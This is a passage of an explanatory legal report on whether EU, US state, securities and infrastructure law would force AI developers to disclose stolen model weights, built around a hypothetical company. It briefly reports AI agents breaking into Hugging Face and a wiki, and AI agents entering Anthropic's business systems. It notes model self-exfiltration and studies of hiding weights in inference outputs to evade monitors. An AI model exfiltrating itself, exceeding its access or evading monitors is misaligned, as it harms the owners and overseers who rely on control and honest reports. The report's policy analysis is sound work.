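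The office may be able to close some of the gap itself, through its power to consider additional reporting requirements. The act's examples of such requirements include information about what happens after a critical safety incident. A rule requiring companies to report every theft of weights would go well beyond that example, and a developer could argue that the legislature had already settled the matter in its definition. But under the act, the office's powers are not limited to the examples. From January 2028 the office must also produce a yearly report with any changes to the law it recommends, so it could ask the legislature to widen the trigger for reporting.

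Illinois has the same injury condition and the same 72-hour limit, counted from reasonable belief. Developers there must report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. One sentence in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as delaying incident reports until 2028. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the 2028 date to the published frameworks and the audits, and its section on incident reports sets no later date. Wilson Sonsini (2026) also describes two waves, with most provisions in the first.

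The audits required by the Illinois law are the part most likely to uncover a theft like Halden's. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the act's framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own practices for protecting weights. The auditor is entitled to see all reasonably necessary materials unredacted. An auditor who compared Halden's access records with its promises might well find the engineer's copy, and would have to describe any material deviation from the requirements. Halden would then have 30 days to publish the auditor's report, but could redact whatever was necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity.

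## Do EU rules require a report when weights are stolen?

If Halden offers its model in Europe, it may have to report the spy's theft to the European Commission, although no American state requires a report. This depends largely on whether Halden signed the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, makes the duty to report depend on harm, as the state laws do. But companies that sign the Code agree to report the theft of weights within five days.

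### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 55 of the Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

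These companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes the provision, which also requires companies to report possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, to inform national authorities. Article 55 separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), by the certification firm Nemko Digital.

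The EU's security duty goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to describe its own security practices and then follow them. Under the EU rule, Halden's security could be unlawfully weak even if Halden had promised nothing. But "adequate" can be interpreted in many ways, and the AI Office can hold a theft against Halden only if it learns of it.

Whether it hears depends on Article 3(49), which defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

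- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The spy's theft fits this list poorly, since nobody has died and no power station has stopped. Halden could argue that it has suffered serious harm to its property, because a foreign government now holds its trade secrets and the definition sets no minimum loss. But the objection from California applies here too, since Halden still has its own copy. A company that would rather keep quiet is also unlikely to make that argument. The item on fundamental rights might apply if the engineer had also taken users' conversations, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. It is much harder to apply to weights alone.

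Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, considered the same harms in the case of a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. None clearly applied, although OpenAI had filed a report. A thief quietly copying a company's weights fits the definition even less clearly than a company disrupting someone else's website.

The EU definition covers more than California's weights category once the thieves start using the model. Serious harm to property is enough, so if they used Halden's model to empty thousands of bank accounts, Halden would probably have to report that under the EU rules but not under California's. Indirect harm also counts, though Halden would still have to connect it to its model.

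Article 73 uses the same definition for a different duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Commission expected the duty to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has since postponed the main high-risk rules. The new dates are December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into certain regulated products, August 2, 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini's blog, WSGR Data Advisor. The postponement does not change Article 55, so it does not give Halden any extra time.

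### The Code's five-day deadline

In the Code's ninth commitment, signatories promise to send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", within five days. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

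The glossary defines exfiltration broadly, as the model itself or any unauthorised person gaining access to weights in secure storage or moving them out. This clearly covers the gang that bought a contractor's password, and it would also cover an intruder who opened the files and copied nothing. The engineer's case is less clear, because Halden had presumably authorised its engineers to use the weights, though it had certainly not authorised the intelligence service that received them.

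A lawyer for a company that did not want to report a theft could still argue that the five-day deadline does not apply. The deadline applies if the involvement of the company's model "led to" the breach. That wording fits a model that hacks another company or copies itself out, but when a person steals the weights, the model is what was stolen, not what led to the breach. The glossary also provides that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code, and the Act defines "serious incident". On this view, the deadline covers only breaches that also cause one of the four harms, so a theft that harms nobody would not trigger it.

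That reading is possible but strained. The definition of exfiltration includes an "unauthorised actor" as well as the model itself, which would be odd if the drafters cared only about what models do. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a foreign government with an unguarded copy of a leading model is close to a central example of such a risk. A signatory that didn't report the one kind of theft the Code mentions would struggle to justify its silence. It would also gain less from silence than it might think, because under the Code a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

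The duty applies, even without proof, when a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena want from American law. But the five days start when the company becomes aware of the involvement, so the nine weeks in which the gang copied Halden's weights would not count toward them.

### What the AI Office would learn

Suppose Halden's security team recognises the spy's theft on March 2. The first report is due by March 7. It must cover:

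- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- which model was involved, and what material documents its involvement;
- what Halden has done or plans to do;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

If Halden doesn't know something yet, it records that it doesn't. Until it has resolved the incident, it sends an update at least every four weeks, so the next one is due by April 4. Resolving an incident means adopting corrective measures, which include repairing the harm "if possible". Halden can therefore resolve the incident while the thieves still have the weights. If it does so on May 1, its final report is due by June 30. That report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns Halden has noticed in its monitoring, such as earlier near misses.

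This is far more than the short description in California's form, and it bears directly on a security claim. The root cause analysis has to describe failures or circumventions of the company's risk mitigations, which under the Code include security measures. If Halden had promised that two employees would approve every access to the weights, it would have to explain how one engineer got around the rule. In the gang's case, an honest account of the dates and the chain of events would reveal the purchased password and the nine weeks.

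The Code defines "non-state external threats" as operations by groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals, who spend several months and up to €1 million and have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. An official could use this definition as a rough standard for judging the gang in Halden's report. If the gang had only bought a password for a few thousand euros, that would cast serious doubt on Halden's announcement about criminal groups.

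However, some of the requirements suit a misbehaving model better than a theft. The root cause analysis must include the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs behind them, but there are none when a person copies a file. No item requires the company to say who the attacker was or how it noticed the theft. Halden must report "to the best of" its knowledge, in as much detail as the severity of the incident warrants, and it will be the first to judge that severity.

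The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. As the law firm act legal describes it, the template closely follows the Code's nine items, so it does little to fill these gaps. The firm would have expected a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, because a bare first notice should be given much less weight than a finished investigation. The reports are confidential under Article 78 of the Act, so outsiders other than the authorities would learn of the theft only if Halden or the Commission chose to tell them.

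Even a signatory that adopted the narrow reading would have to respond to the theft. A theft that hasn't hurt anyone yet is a fair example of what the Code calls a near miss. Hennis points out that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code makes them a possible reason to reassess the company's safety framework and update the Model Report, which describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. Officials could learn of the theft that way, but more slowly and probably in less detail than from an incident report.

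### Companies that did not sign, and models that nobody released

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta did not sign. Article 55 still binds Meta, but the Code's deadlines and its mention of exfiltration do not. That leaves only the words "without undue delay" as a deadline and the four harms as grounds for a report. If someone stole Meta's weights without causing any of these harms, Meta would have a good argument that it owed the AI Office no report. Signatories have made a specific promise, but the promise is not law, so the Commission could fine a signatory for breaking it only by showing that the company had breached the Act.

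A more basic dispute concerns which models the Act covers. A thief may well prefer an unreleased model, because it is likely to be the developer's strongest and rivals cannot try it out. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, finds a structural gap in these definitions, because the security and incident-reporting duties may not apply until release.

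The Commission disagrees. It told the reporter Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties on an advanced model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code supports this position, since signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release, and their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using. But Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that its developer is still testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as placing something on the market.

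The Commission's reading is easiest to defend for a model that Halden later releases. A company has to assess a model's risks before release, so at least some of the duties must begin before then. The reading is also fairly easy to defend for an internal version of a released model with the safeguards removed, since the Code treats such versions as part of the same model. It is harder to defend for a model that Halden trains for its own use and never sells. Halden could argue that the model was never on the market and never will be, and no court has yet rejected that argument.

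Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but that it may not cover future incidents. On their account, whether Europe gets a mandatory report is partly a matter of luck. The same is true of stolen weights. Halden's duty to report could depend on whether the engineer took this year's product or next year's prototype, whether Halden had signed the Code, and what the thieves had done with the model so far, none of which has much to do with how well Halden guarded it.

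### What the Commission can ask for itself

The Commission can act without a report. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which had applied for a year without penalties. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models placed on the market before August 2, 2025, the duties generally begin only in August 2027.

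A recall would do nothing about the thief's copy, but the fines could make Halden more likely to report the theft. With a turnover of €20 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million in California. A company is less likely to ignore the larger fine, provided that its silence was actually a breach.

Article 3(49) limits what a company must report unprompted, but it does not stop the Commission from asking about stolen weights when it checks whether the company's security is adequate. If the AI Office formally asked Halden whether anyone had copied its weights in the past year, Halden could not rely on the definition to answer falsely, and an inaccurate answer could lead to a separate fine.

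The Commission has already begun asking AI developers about model theft. It sent its first requests, titled "Simple request for information", on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the security questions were mainly about how developers reduce risks so that neither humans nor AI can steal the model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get and what developers do with their recommendations.

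Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer these questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests on safety, security and training. Euractiv links that number to questions about copyright and says the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The questions about theft probably went to this smaller group. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

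If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their recent incidents, including how they had changed their security practices in response. These exchanges test a security claim more directly than most incident reports would, and they don't require a theft, though the company still writes the answers.

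The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets the Commission check a company's model by demanding access to its weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, including all the access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, and they must keep what they see confidential. The Commission can also tell the company to switch off logging of the Commission's own access where the evaluation has to stay confidential, which may worry security teams that rely on access logs to detect theft.

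An inspection of this kind could establish whether Halden's two-person rule works, or whether its alarm would detect a slow transfer, but only if the Commission decides to carry one out. According to GovAI's policy brief, the EU regime does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In July 2026 the AI Office had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more, if the 2027 budget allows.

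## Would data-breach, securities or infrastructure law force the disclosure instead?

Older laws would force Halden to disclose the spy's theft only under certain conditions, and a privately owned American company might not meet any of them. Most of these laws protect someone other than the robbed company, such as customers whose data leaked or shareholders. The rule most likely to make a theft of weights public applies to companies listed on an American stock exchange. Anthropic has been listed on one since November 2026.

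### Laws that protect personal data

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of their personal information. California's list includes a name combined with a Social Security number, and an email address combined with its password. Since January 2026, companies have generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected California residents. If more than 500 Californians must be notified, the company must also send a sample notice to the attorney general, who publishes it.

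A file of weights contains no such list of names and passwords, so neither the gang's theft nor the spy's would count. A theft of research secrets wouldn't count either. If the gang had also copied a table of customers' logins, Halden would have to write to those customers. But it would only have to describe the breach in general terms and say which of their data was involved, so the letter might not mention the model.

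The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Under Article 33, a company must notify the national data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high.

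Stolen weights might count as personal data under the GDPR, because models memorise some of their training text and users can sometimes extract it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The authorities must judge this case by case. Hamburg's authority had argued five months earlier that large language models do not store personal data. On the Board's view, copying Halden's weights could be a personal data breach. Halden could still argue that the theft puts nobody at risk, because anyone could have extracted the same passages from its public chatbot. That argument is weaker if the model was unreleased or if the chatbot's filters normally block such passages.

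Even then, the notice would mostly cover roughly how many people are in the training data, what might happen to them and what Halden is doing about it. An authority could investigate how the thief got in, because the GDPR also requires appropriate security for personal data.

### Why a company may keep the loss of its own secrets to itself

Trade secret law treats Halden as the victim. It can sue the engineer, and prosecutors can charge the engineer, but Halden has no duty to tell anyone what happened. This makes sense for most trade secrets. If someone steals a soft drink recipe, the loss falls on the owner, who can decide whether publicity would help. Stolen weights differ because they can be used to hurt strangers, which the older laws did not anticipate. OpenAI's executives similarly chose not to publicise a 2023 intrusion into an internal forum because the hacker had taken no customer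 or partner data.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), describes the same gap for alarming behaviour that a company discovers in testing. The company may have no clear duty to disclose the behaviour if there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific trigger. If thieves take only a private company's model weights, that company could easily be in the same position. It may have promised to tell some customers or business partners about break-ins, but those contracts are usually confidential too.

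Consumer protection law applies more directly to security claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies for deceptive practices, which could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. But this is a power to punish deception, which the FTC must first have reason to suspect. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on August 3, 2026, about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record". Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. If Halden had told nobody about the spy, regulators would have no such record to start from.

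### Laws that protect infrastructure

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could require even a private company to report the loss of its own secrets. A company would have 72 hours to notify CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, once it reasonably believed that a serious enough incident had occurred. However, the duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

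The proposed rule covers companies in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, that are too big to count as small businesses or that meet other criteria. Halden would probably be covered because it is a large technology company. Reportable incidents include a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in a company's information systems, even if nobody is injured. Losing the weights of Halden's best model should meet that description.

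CIRCIA reports would also be unusually useful for testing a security claim. Where applicable, the company would have to describe the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defences in place at the time and the attacker's techniques. It would also have to share any identifying information about whoever it believes was responsible, which the EU's Code of Practice does not require. But the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the public would get only anonymised quarterly summaries. Regulators generally could not punish a company based on its report alone.

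In the EU, the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors. It names cloud providers, data centres and search engines, among others, but not AI developers as such. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that offers remote, on-demand access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, so a company that sells online access to its models might count as a cloud provider. Halden could reply that it sells a model's answers, not computing power. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would find that harder to argue, because they run some of the world's largest clouds.

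If NIS2 does cover Halden as a cloud provider, Halden would almost certainly have to report the theft. A 2024 Commission regulation requires such companies to treat the exfiltration of trade secrets as a significant incident. That would include research secrets as well as weights. Halden would owe the national cybersecurity authority a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report a month later. The final report must give the likely root cause, but the authority would not ordinarily publish the report.

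### What a listed company must tell investors

Listed companies in the United States use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. Anyone can read the form on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) website. This is the only duty discussed here that would make the theft itself public.

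The SEC's definition of an incident covers unauthorised events that endanger any information on systems the company owns or uses. That includes weights and research secrets, even on rented cloud servers. Halden has to file only if the theft is material, which under the courts' test means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The SEC has said that harm to a company's reputation or competitiveness can be material, so the theft could be material even if it has no immediate cost.

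For a company whose value rests on a few models, a foreign government's theft of the best one looks material. Halden's lawyers could argue that it still has the model and all its customers, and that a better model is due in four months. A conglomerate with large profits from advertising or online shopping could make a stronger case that the same theft was immaterial. Even so, the materiality test is much more likely than California's injury condition to require disclosure of a theft before anyone uses the weights.

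If Halden discovered the theft on Monday, March 2, the four business days would start only when it judged the theft material. It must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay". If it did so on March 12, it would have to file by March 18.

The US attorney general can postpone the filing by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary national security cases, a third can add up to 60, and any further delay needs an SEC order. In the spy's case, the public might have to wait until July 16. The danger has to come from the disclosure, so a theft by a foreign government does not automatically qualify. But investigators who were still watching the spy's contacts would have a good reason to ask for a delay.

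The filing must cover the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effects on the company. It does not have to explain how the thief got past the defences, and the company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft reported in its filing that a state-linked group had been copying employees' emails since late November and that it had noticed on January 12. Outsiders could tell from this what kind of attacker it was and that Microsoft had taken about seven weeks to detect it. Microsoft described the method in an attached blog post, which said the hackers had got in through an old test account by trying common passwords.

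### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's plans

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, which a company must file before it goes public. It published the statement on October 26, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. As a public company, Anthropic must now disclose material incidents under Item 1.05.

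OpenAI is at an earlier stage, having said in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Filing a draft does not by itself make a company subject to Item 1.05. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years, and xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. SpaceX went public in June.

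A listing also makes it riskier to mislead investors about earlier incidents. In the risk factors section of the registration statement, the company warns buyers what could go wrong. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A company that knew someone had stolen its weights could therefore face legal action for saying only that someone might steal them.

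Risk factors take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). In one, Anthropic, which uses models to write much of its code, warns that misaligned models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". In another, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), it admits that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". These safeguards target misuse of its models and misbehaviour by them, though, so readers learn little from the admission about how well Anthropic guards the weights. The admission is also too general for them to tell a harmless trick by a user from a serious failure. The SEC does not check such statements for outsiders either, since the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the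 standard notice that no regulator has passed judgement on the document's accuracy.

The drafts may be more revealing. A company that files confidentially must publish its statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Readers could then compare the versions to see whether the company added an incident or softened a warning. The same will be possible for OpenAI if it goes ahead with an offering.

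If a registration statement omits a material fact that it should have included, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. With $81.3 billion of shares sold, a fall to 10% below the offering price could support claims of about $8 billion. But buyers can claim only for losses below the offering price. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above that price, so they could have lost a fifth of their opening value without giving anyone such a claim.

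For statements outside the registration statement, including risk reports and blog posts, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The same rule applies to private companies that sell shares. If Anthropic kept claiming to be protected against most non-state attackers after learning that an ordinary gang had copied its weights, shareholders would have a plausible case. Their case would be much weaker if the company stopped talking about its security, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud. A listed company would still have to disclose a material theft under Item 1.05.

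| Duty | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | Would stolen weights or research secrets count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws (California's terms) | A breach exposes listed kinds of personal information | The people affected, 30 days; the attorney general too if more than 500 | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority, 72 hours | Disputed for weights; usually not for research secrets |
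| CIRCIA, as proposed | A substantial incident at a covered company in a critical sector | CISA, 72 hours | Probably, once a final rule is in force |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at a covered company | National cybersecurity authority, first warning in 24 hours | Yes, if the developer counts as a cloud provider |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material incident at a listed company | The public, four business days after the company judges it material | Yes, if material |

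## Would a company notice that its weights had been copied?

A company would probably notice a hurried theft of its weights, but it could easily miss a slow one. A theft it misses goes unreported, because none of the deadlines in California, in the EU's Code or for listed companies starts before the company knows about the incident. Halden would therefore break no reporting duty if it never noticed the gang.

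### Why copying leaves few signs

SecurityWeek points out that a skilled attacker can copy a file without altering the original. Halden would therefore have to notice the copying, either when the attacker reads the file or when the data leaves the network.

An unauthorized read of the weights is hard to pick out because Halden's own machines read them all the time. Every server that answers customers has to load them, and engineers load them to test or improve the model. A thief using a contractor's password looks like the contractor. But according to RAND, most of these uses don't require unrestricted access to the whole file. A company can therefore put the weights behind an interface that lets people run the model without copying it. An attempt to read the full file would then stand out.

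The size of the weights also helps the defender. Copying Halden's two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours and cause an obvious spike in outgoing traffic. The gang avoided the spike by copying at roughly the rate of a single video stream. A limit on outgoing data forces a thief to copy slowly, which at least gives the company more time to notice. Research secrets don't give the company that time. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

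A company cannot block all outgoing data, because its servers have to send answers to customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied a thief who controls one of these servers and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The company can check for this by rerunning the same questions on a trusted machine and comparing the results. But even an uncompromised server's answers don't match perfectly, because of small numerical differences between runs. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four openly available models and found at least one mismatch in between 41% and 87% of normal answers, so staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off at any mismatch.

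Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add up weak evidence of a leak over many answers. Their method caught the fastest leaks on all four models, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms on normal traffic. It missed some slower leaks even after 250 answers. Those may be too slow to copy a whole model but could reveal a small secret such as a password.

### The leaks that became public

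The two best-known leaks of weights came to light because somebody posted the files online.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers approved case by case. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that a download link appeared on the web forum 4chan on March 3, about a week after Meta began taking requests. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak and seemed to be filing takedown requests. By then, anyone could have a copy. In a letter that the U.S. Senate (2023) published in June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers had received the weights and what safeguards it had used to stop them spreading, so these facts were evidently still not public three months after the leak.

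The French developer Mistral AI had a similar experience. Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, users linked it to Mistral because it used Mistral's prompt format and did unusually well on tests. Some also guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". (Quantizing compresses a model so that it runs on weaker computers.) Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model.

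The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model once a copy turns up. A watermark doesn't alert the owner when someone takes the copy.

RAND cites these cases when it says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Neither case shows much about break-ins at a developer, because Meta and Mistral had both given copies to outsiders, and alarms on the companies' own servers could hardly have detected what a recipient did next.

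The cases are also a poor guide to how often thefts happen. Both leakers made the weights public, but a spy who wants an advantage over rivals, or a gang that plans to sell access, has good reason to keep the theft secret. A list of leaks compiled from public postings would include none of these secret thefts.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Figures on ordinary break-ins give a rough idea of how long a quiet thief might go unnoticed. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that the Google-owned security firm investigated for other companies in 2025. The median intruder had been in the network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean operations that place IT workers inside foreign companies. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, stealthy malware that maintains an intruder's access, lasted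 393 days on average.

The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers want a ransom, they told the victim 44% of the time.

For stolen weights, 122 days is probably a better guide than 14, because a thief who wants to use the model quietly behaves more like a spy than a ransomware gang and won't send a ransom note. The figure for North Korean workers is also relevant to Halden's engineer, since they too are insiders using access their employer gave them.

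AI companies may do better than these victims. Anthropic has reduced standing access to the systems that hold its weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and expanded its monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. But leading developers attract more capable attackers than most companies. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that high tech was the most frequently targeted industry in Mandiant's cases, at 17%, though that category is far wider than AI.

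A more serious problem is that Mandiant's figures include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the median leaves out thefts that nobody noticed. The true times are therefore longer, and the share of victims who find out for themselves is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

A company that finds an intruder also needs logs to establish what the intruder took, and companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. Suppose the gang began copying on the day it got in, and Halden discovered the intrusion after 122 days. The logs would begin on day 33, so Halden would have lost the record of the first login with the purchased password and of about half the copying. It could report that someone had taken model files but might be unable to explain how they got in.

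### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

Anthropic's ability to notice an intruder had a limited public test in October 2026. Cathedral, a security startup founded a few months earlier, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which lets outside researchers look for weaknesses and report them. The agents got in through other companies' software for tasks such as sales and administration. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

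Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held some business contacts and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese article based on the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It added that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools.

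The episode therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about its weights, but it isn't strong evidence for it either. The Slack messages may have been valuable in their own right, because research secrets can leak through such conversations.

Anthropic's detection had mixed results. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." Anthropic cut off the access the same day, much faster than Mandiant's median, and found no evidence that anyone else had used the weaknesses. But the monitoring may have missed other activity, and although Cathedral's own report could help to fill that gap, a thief would not have sent one.

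The two companies disagree about what the intrusion meant. Cathedral's draft report describes a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did during the intrusion. Cathedral said that it had accessed as little data as possible. Each company had an interest in its own account, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic published its registration statement for the share sale on the day the story broke.

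Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. Stamos thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of leaving things out of its report, presumably after comparing the report with its own logs, which suggests that the logs were fairly good. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. They know about the intrusion only because Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security problems at leading AI developers, according to people 凤凰网 describes as familiar with the matter. Anthropic informed federal officials, but SB 53 would not have required a report about salary records and Slack messages.

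### The incentive not to look

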